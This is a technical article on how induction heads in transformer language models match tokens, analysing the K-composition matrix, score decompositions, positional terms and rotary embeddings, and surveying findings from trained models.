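q = [x @ W_Q.T for x in parts]              # 13 partial queries, n x 64
k = [x @ W_K.T for x in parts]              # 13 partial keys, n x 64

term[g, h] = q[g] @ k[h].T / sqrt(64)       # n x n, for each of 169 pairs
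total = sum of all term[g, h]               # compare with the model's scores
```

The fourth step catches most mistakes because the sum must equal the true score, apart from rounding, at every pair of positions that the mask allows. If it doesn't, a part is usually missing, such as a bias or the position vector that some models add to queries and keys. Each of these needs its own entry in the list of parts. The method also works with finer parts. An update in the Transformer Circuits Thread uses learned features of the residual stream instead of whole head outputs.

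### Why the ranking uses variation

A term that adds 20 at every key position leaves attention unchanged, just as adding a constant to a row of $M$ does. But a term that adds 5 at one position and nothing elsewhere can determine where the head attends. Ranking by standard deviation across key positions, rather than by average size, correctly places the second term above the first, whose standard deviation is 0.

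Nearly constant terms arise easily. For example, a first-layer head that attends to the start token from every position writes almost the same vector everywhere, so it makes almost the same contribution to every later key.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, rank components by this standard deviation. They split only the key and leave the query whole, so a second-layer head in our model would have 13 terms instead of 169. To check the ranking, they subtracted one component at a time from the input of all later attention layers and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Across Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlation between a component's score and how much worse the predictions became was between 0.72 and 0.96 among components in the same layer. This is good evidence that variation indicates which components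 matter, but weaker evidence for the ranking of individual terms, because subtracting a component from an attention layer's input also changes the queries and values.

The standard deviation can understate the importance of a term that matches at a single position. Suppose the $M$ term adds 5.4 at one of 50 positions and nothing at the others. Its standard deviation is only 0.76, so a noisy term with a standard deviation of 1 ranks above it, even though the noise has much less effect on where the head attends. We should therefore also compute each term's *target margin*, which is its value at the correct position minus its average over the other key positions. The margins are signed, and all 169 add up to the margin of the whole score.

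A second run on random tokens without repetition is a useful control, because a term that varies just as much there is probably not responsible for the matching. Chen and colleagues used a similar comparison on a task where GPT-2 Small must choose which of two names completes a sentence. First-layer components received a lot of credit on every prompt, including matched control prompts with the task removed. The components in layers 2–6 that are known to matter appeared in the results 30–70 percentage points less often on the control prompts.

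### Terms that cancel

A large term may not matter, because another term may cancel it. Such cancellation is plausible. Elhage and colleagues noticed heads that attend mainly to their own position and have OV matrices with strongly negative eigenvalues, and suggested that these heads may delete information from the residual stream. If such a head deleted the part of each embedding that the induction head's keys read, its key-side term would cancel $D$.

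Let $D$ have a diagonal of +3 in the five-token example, and let a deleting head contribute −3 at the same positions. The scores are then the original ones, and we can try removing each term:

| Removed | Score of each "a" | Attention to "b" |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.6 | 97.5% |
| the $D$ term | −2.4 | 99% |
| the deleting head's term | 3.6 | 75% |
| both | 0.6 | 97.5% |

The diagonal of $D$ and the deleting head's term cancel, so together they have no effect. Looking only at the diagonal would suggest that the head wastes a quarter of its attention, while removing only the deleting head's term would suggest that it is essential for induction. Target margins reveal the cancellation because terms that cancel at the same positions have margins of opposite sign. Removing both terms together then confirms it.

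Removal can also make a term look less important than it is. If two terms each add 5.4 to the score of "b", removing either one lowers the attention to "b" only from 99.99% to about 97.5%, because the softmax was already close to its maximum. Removing both lowers the score to 0 and the attention to about 15%. Terms are therefore worth testing in groups, with the change in score recorded as well as the change in attention.

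A term can be removed by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average over the key positions. Both give the same attention, because the average shifts all of a query's scores equally. The term can also be replaced with values from another text, which keeps its usual size and variation but breaks its connection to the present text.

To measure the effect on the model's predictions, we put the new attention weights into the induction head and leave its values and all the other heads' outputs unchanged. To measure V-composition, Elhage and colleagues instead fixed every attention pattern and removed paths through the OV matrices. They found that paths through two heads contributed little in their two-layer model. Their experiment can't detect a change in a score term because the patterns are fixed, but they note that variants of it could isolate Q- or K-composition.

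### How far the M term gets on its own

The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* removes terms in groups on real text. Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about a model by replacing everything the hypothesis treats as unimportant with values from another text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

The model had two attention-only layers with eight heads each, so the expansion has $9 \times 9 = 81$ terms. The model's loss was 0.160 on tokens chosen because induction helps predict what follows them. It rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received an entirely different text. Each percentage below is the share of that increase removed by restoring part of the induction heads' true input.

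| True input to the induction heads | Content terms left intact | Loss restored |
|---|---|---|
| queries from the embeddings only | 9 | 51% |
| keys from the previous-token head only | 9 | 79% |
| values from the embeddings only | 81 | 90% |
| all three restrictions together | 1 | 35% |

The last row keeps only the $M$ term, and the earlier head could pass on only the token one position back. This restored about a third of the loss, so the simplest account of an induction head leaves out much of what these two heads use. The figure may be somewhat low, because the replacement adds traces of unrelated tokens to the queries and keys, which can produce false matches.

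Restricting the queries did the most damage, and the post's later experiments show what information the restriction had left out. Allowing every first-layer head to pass on information about the current token, with attention patterns taken from another text, raised the figure for the queries from 51% to 76%. Including the two preceding tokens raised it to 87%. Three first-layer heads often attended to copies of the current token elsewhere in the text. Treating those heads as if they attended to the current position raised the figure to 97% for the queries and 86% for all the restrictions together.

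Most of the improvement in the queries therefore came from the current token itself, as transformed by the first layer. A head that attends to its own position, or to another copy of the same token, writes a second version of that token into the residual stream. When the query uses this version and the key uses what the previous-token head wrote, the result is one of the $P_{gh}$ terms. Like $M$, this term compares the current token with the one before the key position. Token matching in such a model is spread over several terms, so a weak diagonal in $M$ doesn't show that the matching is weak.

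We can collect these terms in one matrix. Let $\alpha_g$ be the average share of attention that first-layer head $g$ gives to copies of the current token, including the one at its own position. Then

$$M_{\text{full}} = W_E^T \Big( I + \sum_g \alpha_g W_{OV}^g \Big)^{\!T} W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E.$$

When every $\alpha_g$ is zero, $M_{\text{full}}$ equals $M$. Otherwise only the left factor changes, from $(W_Q W_E)^T$ to $\big(W_Q (I + \sum_g \alpha_g W_{OV}^g) W_E\big)^T$. The rank is still at most 64, and all the measures of the diagonal still apply. Unlike $M$, $M_{\text{full}}$ requires running the first layer on some text to estimate the $\alpha_g$. If its diagonal is much stronger than that of $M$, the second version of the current token, which the first-layer heads add to the embedding, contributes to the match.

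## How are positional terms separated from token matching?

The expansion into 169 terms included only the tokens' contributions. An attention score usually also depends on the tokens' positions, and a positional term can outweigh a match just as a token term can. In the earlier example, "d a b c a", the direct-path term added 3 to the score of both copies of "a". Suppose the head also has a positional term that adds 3 to the score of the query's own position.

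| Added to the matching scores | Attention to "b" | To the earlier "a" | To the current "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 97.5% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| direct-path term, +3 | 75% | 12% | 12% |
| own position, +3 | 85% | 0.7% | 14% |
| both | 22% | 4% | 74% |

Either term alone leaves "b" with most of the attention. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so each +3 multiplies a position's weight by about 20. But position 5 receives both terms, which multiply its weight by about 400. A preference of −3 for the current position would have the opposite effect, raising the attention on "b" from 75% to 85%.

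The form of the positional terms depends on how the model encodes position.

### Position vectors in queries and keys only

The 2021 models add a sinusoidal vector $p_i$ to the input of each query and key, and nowhere else. The second-layer score is then $(x_i^1 + p_i)^T W_{QK}\,(x_j^1 + p_j)$, which multiplies out into four parts:

| Part | Formula | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| token–token | $(x_i^1)^T W_{QK}\, x_j^1$ | the 169 terms, including $M$ |
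| token–position | $(x_i^1)^T W_{QK}\, p_j$ | make certain current tokens favour certain places |
| position–token | $p_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j^1$ | favour certain tokens, by an amount that depends on where the query stands |
| position–position | $p_i^T W_{QK}\, p_j$ | favour certain distances, whatever the text |

With the position vector as a fourteenth part on each side, the full expansion has 196 terms.

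The last part can favor a particular distance because the position vectors are sinusoidal. For one frequency $\omega$, the vector at position $i$ contains the pair $(\cos\omega i, \sin\omega i)$. If $W_{QK}$ rotates that pair by an angle $\varphi$, the product is $\cos(\omega(i-j) - \varphi)$, which depends only on the distance. The product peaks at the query's own position when $\varphi = 0$ and one position back when $\varphi = \omega$. If $W_{QK}$ reflects the pair instead, the product is a wave in $i+j$, so this part can also depend on absolute position.

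The earlier head's values don't include $p_j$, so its output contains no position vector. $M$ is therefore exactly the matrix we derived. Position affects the K-composition term only through the earlier head's attention pattern and $p_i$ in the later head's query.

### Position vectors in the residual stream

GPT-2 instead adds a learned position vector to the token embedding at the start, so $x_j^0 = W_E t_j + p_j$. Every head can therefore read and copy position. When the previous-token head attends from $j$ to $j-1$, it writes a transformed copy of $p_{j-1}$ along with the preceding token.

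Let $W_P$ hold one position vector per column, and write $X = W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ for the weights between the two embeddings. Placing $W_E$ and $W_P$ side by side on both ends gives a block matrix over tokens and positions:

$$\begin{pmatrix} W_E^T X W_E & W_E^T X W_P \\ W_P^T X W_E & W_P^T X W_P \end{pmatrix}$$

The upper left block is $M$. The upper right block compares the current token with the position that the earlier head read, and the lower left block compares the query's position with the token that head read. The lower right block compares the two positions, which lets the induction head prefer matches at a certain distance. The 2021 models have only the left-hand column of blocks. The rank of the whole matrix is still at most 64, so the four blocks share the same 64 dimensions.

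The other routes through the first layer expand into blocks just as the direct path does. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, worked out this expansion for the first layer of GPT-2, where the direct path is the only one. They found six terms: the four blocks and two from the query's bias. The key's bias drops out because it adds the same amount at every key position.

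The formula also keeps layer normalization, which divides each vector by a scale that depends on both its token and its position. The query's scale is the same for all key positions, so it only sharpens or flattens the attention. The key's scale differs from position to position, so even the token–token term changes when a token moves. The split into blocks is therefore only approximate unless the scales are held fixed, which the 169 terms also required.

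Kamoda and colleagues analysed only GPT-2's weights and found that its position vectors favour nearby tokens in the first layer. One component lowers the attention score roughly in proportion to distance, and another is sinusoidal.

### Folding the average position into the token term

GPT-2 adds a position vector to every token embedding, so no head receives the token embedding alone. $M$ leaves the position vector out. We can get a more realistic token matrix by adding the average position vector $\bar p$ to every embedding and treating only the deviations $p_j - \bar p$ as positional.

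Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, made this split in a small model trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The model had one attention head, a width of 32 and learned position vectors. Only the last position produces the answer, so they added that position's vector to the query side and the average position vector to the key side. This split the score into a 64-by-64 token matrix and a 64-by-4 positional matrix.

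In the token matrix, raising the number at the key position by one raised the score by about 1.24, almost regardless of the number at the query. The entries of the positional matrix averaged about 0.31. Setting that matrix to zero left average accuracy across 151 trained models at 99.9%, which shows that the split worked and that position hardly mattered. We would expect this because the task is to find the largest of four numbers, which doesn't depend on their order. The result therefore doesn't indicate how large the positional part would be in a language model.

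Folding $\bar p$ into both sides of $M$ gives

$$\bar M[a,b] = M[a,b] + \bar p^{\,T} X\, W_E t_b + \underbrace{(W_E t_a + \bar p)^T X\, \bar p}_{\text{same for every } b}.$$

Centring the rows removes the last term. The middle term comes from the query side and adds the same amount to every entry in a column, so it changes attention. Folding therefore affects attention only through these column shifts. If the top-entry share is much lower in $\bar M$ than in $M$, the bare embeddings left out a general preference for positions after certain tokens.

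### Plotting what remains by distance

After folding, the positional remainder of the K-composition term is

$$(W_E t_i + p_i)^T X\, (p_{j-1} - \bar p)$$

for an ideal previous-token head. We average it over many current tokens, divide by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ and plot it against $i-j$. A flat line means that this term favours no distance. A slope of 2 between the nearest and the farthest positions means that a match needs 2 more to win at the far end. The query's own $p_i$ also changes the folded token term, so it is worth repeating the plot at several query positions.

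The formula doesn't include the positional information that other first-layer heads write. The post *positional kernels of attention heads* includes it by averaging the head's keys at each position over about 500 texts. If the average content is the same at every position, differences between these averages come from position. The dot products of a query with the average keys give positional scores, and the softmax of those scores gives what the head's attention would be if it depended only on position.

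For three known induction heads in GPT-2 Small, this positional attention was close to uniform. The post measures its spread by $1/\sum_j p_j^2$, where $p_j$ here is the attention at position $j$. This measure equals $n$ when attention is uniform over $n$ tokens, and it barely changes when attention slopes gently. If attention rose steadily until the newest position got twice as much as the oldest, the measure would still be 96% of $n$. So these heads have no strong positional preference but could have a weak one.

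*'Recency bias' in an induction head* reports a weak recency bias in a two-layer attention-only model. On 48 random tokens without repetition, the model's induction head attended more to recent tokens than to early ones. The trend persisted after the position vectors were removed. The tentative explanation is that first-layer heads that spread their attention write shorter vectors later in the text, because an average of many unrelated vectors is shorter than an average of a few. For unrelated vectors of length 1, the average of two has length 0.71 and the average of fifty has length 0.14. The shortening would favour recent positions if these vectors lower the attention score.

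A positional term can therefore survive even after we subtract every block that contains $W_P$. Finding it requires running the model.

### Varying the spacing of a repeat

The usual test on repeated random tokens uses a block of fixed length, so every match is at the same distance. A head that always attended a fixed number of positions back, such as 24, could therefore pass without matching tokens. To separate the two, we need to test the same match at several distances.

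The recency post does this with 13-token sequences. Each sequence begins with a start token and ends with "A". "A B" appears near the beginning, and "A C" appears later, at one of seven places. All other tokens are random, and the results are averages over 2,000 sequences. When "A C" was far from the end, the model gave "B" and "C" about the same probability. When the second "A" was within four tokens of the end, the probability of "C" rose clearly while that of "B" hardly changed. $M$ has the same entry for both successors, so the difference has to come from elsewhere in the model. The induction head did attend more to "C" as it came closer to the end.

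To separate positional terms from token matching, it is better to use one match per sequence, move it while the query stays in place, and record the score before the softmax. Moving the query and the match together then shows whether the head depends on distance or on absolute position.

We can also run the model on position vectors alone or on embeddings alone. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* does this for the previous-token head of a two-layer model. With positions only, the head put all its attention on the previous position. With both inputs, it split its attention mainly between the previous position and the start token, with about 7% each on the current position and the position two back.

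The random tokens contributed nearly the same score at every position except the start token, and adding a constant to the scores doesn't flatten the attention peak. The flattening more likely comes from layer normalization, which reduces the position vector's share of the input when a token embedding is also present. Running the head on positions alone therefore makes its attention look sharper than it is on text.

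### Rotary embeddings

Many newer models use rotary embeddings, which add no vector anywhere. They split each query and each key into pairs of numbers and rotate every pair by an angle proportional to the position, fast for some pairs and slow for others. When the head takes the dot product, the two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance, as *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) derives. If we write $\text{Rot}(\delta)$ for that combined rotation at distance $\delta = i - j$, the K-composition term has a separate matrix for every distance:

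$$M_\delta = W_E^T\, W_Q^T\, \text{Rot}(\delta)\, W_K\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E.$$

In "d a b c a", the token "b" is two positions back from the final "a", so the match uses $M_2[a,a]$. The token "c" is one position back, so its score uses $M_1[a,b]$. Because the softmax compares entries from different matrices, a dominant diagonal in each matrix no longer guarantees that the match scores highest. $M_2[a,a]$ must also exceed the entries that other positions take from $M_1$, $M_3$ and so on.

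The mean of row "a" differs between distances, so centring the row removes a real positional preference. We should plot both the row means and the diagonal's margin over them against the distance $\delta$.

Multiplying the weights without any rotation gives $M_0$, the matrix for a head attending to its own position. It can greatly overstate the match at other distances. *Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)* gives the formula for a query and a key that are the same vector before rotation. Each pair contributes its squared length times $\cos(\delta\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the pair's angle per position. Suppose that a diagonal entry is 10 at distance zero, in a head of width 64 with the common choice of angles (from 1 down to about 1/7,500 per position):

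| Distance | Equal strength in all 32 pairs | Slowest pair only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 10 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 9.9 |

A head can match tokens almost independently of distance by using only slow pairs, but it then has fewer dimensions for distinguishing them. The two heads in the table have the same entry in $M_0$.

Averaging $M_\delta$ over all distances nearly cancels the contribution of the fastest pair. This pair turns by one radian per position, so its contribution is positive at distance 0 and strongly negative at distance 3. If a head used fast pairs to match tokens only over short distances, the average would show almost no diagonal. It is safer to report the diagonal at several distances, including those at which the test repeats occur.

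This takes little compute because the rotation acts in the middle of the chain. With the factors $L$ and $R$ from before, $M_\delta = L\,\text{Rot}(\delta)\,R$, and its average diagonal entry is the trace of $\text{Rot}(\delta)\,(RL)$ divided by the vocabulary size. We compute the 64 by 64 matrix $RL$ once and reuse it for every distance. Some models rotate only part of each query and key, and the unrotated part adds the same matrix to $M_\delta$ at every distance.

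Position multiplies the token comparison here instead of adding to it, so there is no positional block to subtract. We can use a shuffling test instead. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026) calls a head positional if its attention stays at the same positions when the tokens are shuffled, and symbolic if its attention moves with the tokens. A head with uniform attention meets both definitions, so we also need to check that the attention is concentrated. To apply the test to an induction head, we have to move each token together with the one before it, because the key depends on both.

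Urrutia and colleagues trained 12-layer rotary models, with one head per layer, on two tasks. In one, the model has to go back the number of steps given in the sequence. In the other, it has to match a letter with the same letter in an earlier pair, which is close to what an induction head does. The letter task needed only symbolic heads, while the number task needed both symbolic and positional heads. The models also generalized better on the letter task to sequences longer than those in training. Rotary heads can therefore learn matching that depends little on distance, but the scores don't show which pairs of dimensions produce it.

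### Where the head attends when nothing matches

When the current token has not appeared earlier in the context, induction heads usually attend to the first token, as they did in the 2021 models. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* describes a head in GPT-2 Small that attended mostly to the beginning-of-sequence token during the first pass through a block of random tokens. During the second pass, it switched to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token.

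Adding a start token with a fixed score of 4 to the front of the five-token example gives "b" 79% of the attention and the start token 19%. If the last token is a new token "e" instead of "a", nothing matches and the start token gets 90%.

Elhage and colleagues note that the value vector is small at a token the head attends to by default. They therefore multiply each attention weight by the length of the corresponding value vector to show how much information the head moves from each token.

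A head's preference for the first token can come from the token itself or from its position. Kamoda and colleagues identify layer normalization as the source of attention to the first token in GPT-2's first layer. In the two-layer model above, the previous-token head still attended to the start token when the embeddings had no position vectors, so there the preference comes from the token itself. Putting an ordinary token first, or moving the start token elsewhere, distinguishes the two cases.

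These tests can also disrupt the model's predictions in other ways. The same two-layer model gave "B" a probability of 0.055 when a start token preceded the earlier "A B", but about 0.000007 when the pair began at the first position with no start token. Repeats used to measure matching should therefore begin after the start token, and averages over distance should leave out the first few positions.

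### Induction through the queries

When the residual stream contains position vectors, a model can perform induction with no diagonal in $M$ at all. The exercises from the Transformer Circuits Thread build this circuit by hand and call it pointer arithmetic. On "d a b c a", it works as follows:

1. At position 5, a first-layer head compares the current token with the token at each key position and finds "a" at positions 2 and 5. A positional term lowers the score of its own position, so it attends to position 2.
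2. Its OV matrix copies the position vector, not the token, so it writes a version of $p_2$ into the residual stream at position 5.
3. The second-layer head forms its query from this vector. Its QK matrix rotates the vector forward by one position, which turns $p_2$ into $p_3$.
4. The keys contain each position's own vector, so position 3 gets the highest score, and the head copies "b".

This is Q-composition. The token matching happens in the first layer, as a dominant diagonal in that head's own $W_E^T W_{QK} W_E$. The second-layer head compares only positions, through the matrix

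$$W_P^T\, (W_{OV}^g)^T\, W_{QK}\, W_P,$$

where $g$ is the first-layer head. This is the position–position block of the query-side term $N_g$. Its large entries lie one place off the diagonal, in the row for position 2 and the column for position 3, for example. $M$ can be zero throughout.

If $M$ has no diagonal in GPT-2, we still have to check this block for every first-layer head that attends to earlier copies of the current token before ruling out an induction head. The 2021 models and rotary models don't need the check for this circuit, because their value matrices never receive a position vector to copy.

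## What has been found when the matrix was computed in trained models?

Elhage and colleagues computed the K-composition term in a trained two-layer model and used its eigenvalues to test whether the induction heads match tokens. The model had 12 heads of width 64 in each layer, like most of the models in their 2021 paper.

### The eigenvalue plot of 2021

Each head was plotted by two eigenvalue-positivity ratios, one for its K-composition term with the previous-token head and one for its OV circuit. The OV circuit is the token-by-token matrix that describes how attending to a token affects the model's prediction of each possible next token. All the induction heads fell in the extreme right-hand corner of the plot, where both ratios are high.

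The K-composition ratio is more informative than the OV ratio. Many ordinary heads also copy, so a high OV ratio doesn't distinguish an induction head from them, but a high K-composition ratio is very unlikely to arise by chance.

But Elhage and colleagues chose these heads partly for their K-composition, so they themselves raise the concern that the finding is circular. They reply that K-composition can be large without being positive, which is still true after the correction to the composition scores. Choosing the heads this way also gave no reason to expect positive OV eigenvalues.

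It would still be better to choose the heads by their behaviour and then look at their weights. The 2021 paper partly addresses this by running the chosen heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times and checking that they attend to the right places. But it tests only heads that had passed the first selection, in one model.

A replication soon followed. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports that induction heads appeared reliably in two-layer attention-only models, often one per model, together with one previous-token head. His team replaced each head's attention scores with an idealized version and measured how much of the loss from deleting the head this avoided:

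| Idealized attention | Loss difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Previous-token head: exactly one position back | 99% |
| Induction head: the first token, and exact matches of one token | about 65% |
| Induction head: the same, plus matches of two tokens | about 75% |

The previous-token head therefore behaves almost exactly as its name suggests, while a quarter of the induction head's contribution doesn't fit the simple rule. The causal scrubbing experiment, in which the $M$ term alone restored 35% of the loss, restricted the routes by which information could reach the head. Redwood's test instead left those routes open and replaced only the resulting attention. The two results are compatible because a head can follow the matching rule fairly closely while using several terms besides $M$.

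Scherlis also describes the weights, where K-composition with the previous-token head dominates the induction head's QK circuit. The previous-token head's OV matrix writes the preceding token in directions separate from the embeddings, and the induction head's QK matrix reverses this step. The product $W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ then acts roughly like the identity on embeddings, which gives $M$ its diagonal. The same arrangement can also keep the direct-path matrix $D$ small.

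### One trace for all the earlier heads

The 2021 plot requires somebody to decide which first-layer head is the previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues (2022) avoided this choice with a measure that uses every earlier head. For a given later head, they:

1. measured how much attention each earlier head $h$ gives to the previous position, averaged over an example text, which we can call $\alpha_h$;
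2. computed the K-composition matrix $M_h$ for each earlier head;
3. added these matrices together, each weighted by its $\alpha_h$;
4. took the trace of the sum.

The third step weights each $M_h$ by $\alpha_h$, the average of $A^h_{j,j-1}$, because the token just before key position $j$ adds $A^h_{j,j-1}\, M_h[t_i, t_{j-1}]$ to the attention score through head $h$. A diagonal entry of the weighted sum is therefore roughly what all the earlier heads together add to the score when the token before the key matches the current token. Suppose one head gives 0.8 of its attention to the previous position and has an average diagonal entry of 6, while another spreads its attention equally over the last five tokens and has an average diagonal entry of 4. Together they add $0.8 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 4 = 5.6$, compared with 4.8 from the first head alone.

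The calculation stays cheap however many heads there are, because

$$\sum_h \alpha_h M_h = W_E^T\, W_{QK} \Big( \sum_h \alpha_h W_{OV}^h \Big) W_E.$$

The sum has the same form as a single $M$, so we can again get its trace from a 64 by 64 matrix. This matters in deeper models because the sum can include many heads. In the attention-only models studied, the induction heads formed in the last layer, so for an induction head in a six-layer model, the sum covers 60 earlier heads.

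The recipe keeps only routes in which the query comes from the current token's embedding and each earlier head reads an embedding directly. It therefore leaves out the second copies of the current token that helped so much in the causal scrubbing experiment, as well as anything an MLP layer wrote.

Olsson and colleagues tracked this trace in small models with and without MLP layers. The models had up to six layers, and each was trained on about 10 billion tokens, with a snapshot every 50 steps. Induction heads formed at roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens, when the models abruptly got better at in-context learning. In the attention-only models, the trace correlated well with the heads' prefix-matching score. This score is a head's average attention to the correct positions when a block of 25 random tokens appears four times in a row.

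That correlation answers the charge of circularity better than the argument about signs does, because it doesn't depend on choosing heads by their K-composition, and the prefix-matching score is computed entirely from attention patterns. If the sign or size of the K-composition term had nothing to do with induction, there would be no reason to expect the two measures to correlate.

The trace curves also bend at about 5 billion tokens, well after the induction heads had formed. Olsson and colleagues attribute this to a change in the training schedule that reduced weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero. If each of the six matrices in the chain grew by 5%, the trace would grow by 34%, but the positivity ratio and the top-entry share wouldn't change. Those two measures are therefore better for following a head through training.

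An induction head can also have a high prefix-matching score when the trace is low. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 use pointer arithmetic, which does not require a diagonal in any $M_h$.

### A model small enough to show every entry

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, researchers have to summarize the matrix. In *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues trained two-layer models on a vocabulary of 65 characters, so they could plot all 4,225 entries.

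The training sequences are 256 characters long and mostly follow the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare's plays. In each sequence, however, a few "trigger" characters are always followed by a fixed output character. For example, if "t" is a trigger and its output is "q", then "q" follows every "t" in that sequence. The triggers and their outputs can differ between sequences, so the model can't predict the first "q" after a "t", but it can predict all the later ones from what followed "t" earlier in the sequence.

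A standard two-layer transformer with one head per layer predicted these later outputs with 95% accuracy. When the triggers were the same characters in every sequence, accuracy was over 99%. A one-layer model reached only about 55%.

Bietti and colleagues then simplified the model so that each weight matrix would have one identifiable job. They fixed $W_Q$ to the identity in both layers, so that $W_K$ alone is the QK matrix. They also froze the embeddings and the first head's $W_O$ and $W_V$ at their random starting values. For this model,

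$$M = W_E^T\, W_K\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E,$$

where $W_K$ belongs to the second layer and is the only factor that training changes. At the start, the random $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ turns each embedding into a vector nearly perpendicular to all the embeddings, so there is no diagonal. Any diagonal that appears later is something the second layer's $W_K$ has learned.

After training, the diagonal entries dominated the plot. Some were noticeably weaker, and these seemed to belong to rarer characters. Capital letters, for example, had weaker diagonal entries than lowercase letters. They are less common in the data, so they are triggers less often.

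Bietti and colleagues explain this by treating $W_K$ as an associative memory, a sum with one term per token. Training strengthens a term whenever it is useful, so frequent triggers get stronger terms than rare ones. Many tokens in a language model's vocabulary are far rarer than a capital letter in Shakespeare. If the diagonal of a language model's matrix follows the same pattern, an average over all 50,000 rows will understate how well the head matches tokens in ordinary text, unless we weight the rows by frequency.

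When the triggers were the same in every sequence, the induction head was active only on repeats of those characters, whereas with random triggers it was active on every repeated character. A head trained with fixed triggers would still look like an induction head if we tested it only on text full of those triggers. Testing it on random tokens, or checking every row of $M$, would show that most characters have no match.

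The main measurement in the paper, the recall probe, is close to the top-entry share, but it compares entries within a column, while the softmax compares entries within a row. For each preceding token (column), the probe finds the current token with the highest score and counts how often the two are the same. For the two-token matrix with rows $(-1, 2)$ and $(-4, 5)$, the recall is 100%, although the head would attend to positions after "b" whatever the current token was. This probably makes little difference in Bietti and colleagues' models, because the diagonal stands out in their plot of the whole matrix.

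However, this model avoids the main difficulty of a real one because its heads are as wide as its 128-dimensional residual stream, so $M$ can have full rank and could even be an exact identity matrix. Bietti and colleagues also argue that a narrow head can store the same pairs if it is wide enough to keep the projected embeddings nearly perpendicular. When they trained a less simplified model, with learned embeddings, layer normalization and an MLP layer, the recall probes behaved similarly.

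With four heads per layer, one first-layer head provided most of the attention to the previous token, but several second-layer heads performed induction, so no single pair of heads accounts for all of the model's induction. How these functions are split among the heads can differ between training runs.

### How training builds the diagonal

Bietti and colleagues also used the frozen layers to find the order in which the parts of an induction head develop. They kept some of the matrices at their starting values for the first 300 training steps and measured what the others learned during that time.

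The second head's output matrix had to be learned first. The head can learn to copy even while its attention is uniform, because the correct output of a trigger always occurs earlier in the sequence, while other characters may not. Training the attention weights without this matrix achieved nothing, because attending to the right position doesn't improve the prediction until the head copies what it attends to.

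Of the two attention layers, the second was the easier to train alone. A diagonal in $M$ can therefore begin to form while the first head still attends equally to everything before it. We can see how little such a diagonal does by itself in the five-token example, "d a b c a". With 6 on the diagonal and uniform attention in the first layer, the term at each position is 6 times the share of "a" among the tokens so far:

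| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | d | a | b | c | a |
| Share of "a" so far | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 2/5 |
| Score | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Attention | 2% | 46% | 17% | 10% | 25% |

The token "b" gets 17% of the attention, compared to 97.5% with a good previous-token head and the same $M$. But the positions after the first "a" score higher than the position before it, and training can improve on this difference.

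Bietti and colleagues prove that a version of this order holds in a simplified setting with unlimited data, where three gradient steps are enough to build an induction head. The first step updates the output matrix, the second updates the later head's $W_K$, and the third updates the earlier head's $W_K$. In the real training runs, learning the two attention layers together still seemed to help, possibly because each makes the other more useful.

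The previous-token head learned early positions much faster than late ones. A trigger's first occurrence is usually near the start of a sequence, and attending to that one is enough. In these models, each position has its own vector, so the head also has to store a separate association for each position. Wang and Sato show that the construction also works with relative positions, by changing only the first layer's key matrix to store one association per token. The later head's weights, and so $M$, can stay the same.

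Random triggers in the training data slowed the learning of the attention weights, because $W_K$ had to store more characters. The diagonal of $M$ formed less completely when the outputs followed ordinary letter-pair statistics instead of being uniformly random. A likely reason is that the model's feed-forward layer, the counterpart of an MLP layer, could already predict many of those outputs, leaving the induction head less to learn from.

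*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) drops Bietti and colleagues' assumption that the useful information always lies one position back. In its task, each token depends on a single parent, which can be at any earlier position. The parent positions are the same in every sequence, but the probabilities linking a parent to its child vary between sequences. The paper proves that gradient descent on a simplified two-layer attention-only model makes the first layer attend from each position to its parent. If the parent is always the previous position, the first layer acts as a previous-token head.

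The proof relies on the gradient measuring the $\chi^2$-mutual information between the tokens at two positions, which is a measure of how strongly they depend on each other. This dependence can't grow as information passes from one token to the next, so a token depends most on its parent. In a chain of 0s and 1s where each token repeats the previous one with probability 0.9, the $\chi^2$-mutual information is 0.64 between neighbours and 0.41 between tokens two apart, so the gradient is larger for the neighbour. This explains how training produces the earlier head's attention pattern $A$. When a position has several parents, one head isn't enough, and the paper finds that trained models divide the parents among several heads.

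More recent training runs on ordinary text gave similar results for when induction appears and how many layers it needs. Andy Catruna and Emilian Radoi trained attention-only models with one, two and three layers on web text for *Induction in Both Directions* (2026). The one-layer models never learned induction. The deeper ones went from almost none to strong induction after 8,000 to 24,000 steps, or about 0.5 to 1.6 billion tokens at 65,536 tokens per step. This range overlaps with the 1 to 3 billion tokens that Olsson and colleagues reported for models of a different width.

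### Masked diffusion models, where M is the wrong matrix

Catruna and Radoi trained two versions of each model with the same architecture. One predicts the next token, like the models discussed so far, and the other is a masked diffusion model. In the diffusion model, every hidden position holds the same mask token, so the queries built from the embeddings at those positions all use the same row of $M$. A large diagonal entry in that row would only draw attention to positions that follow another mask.

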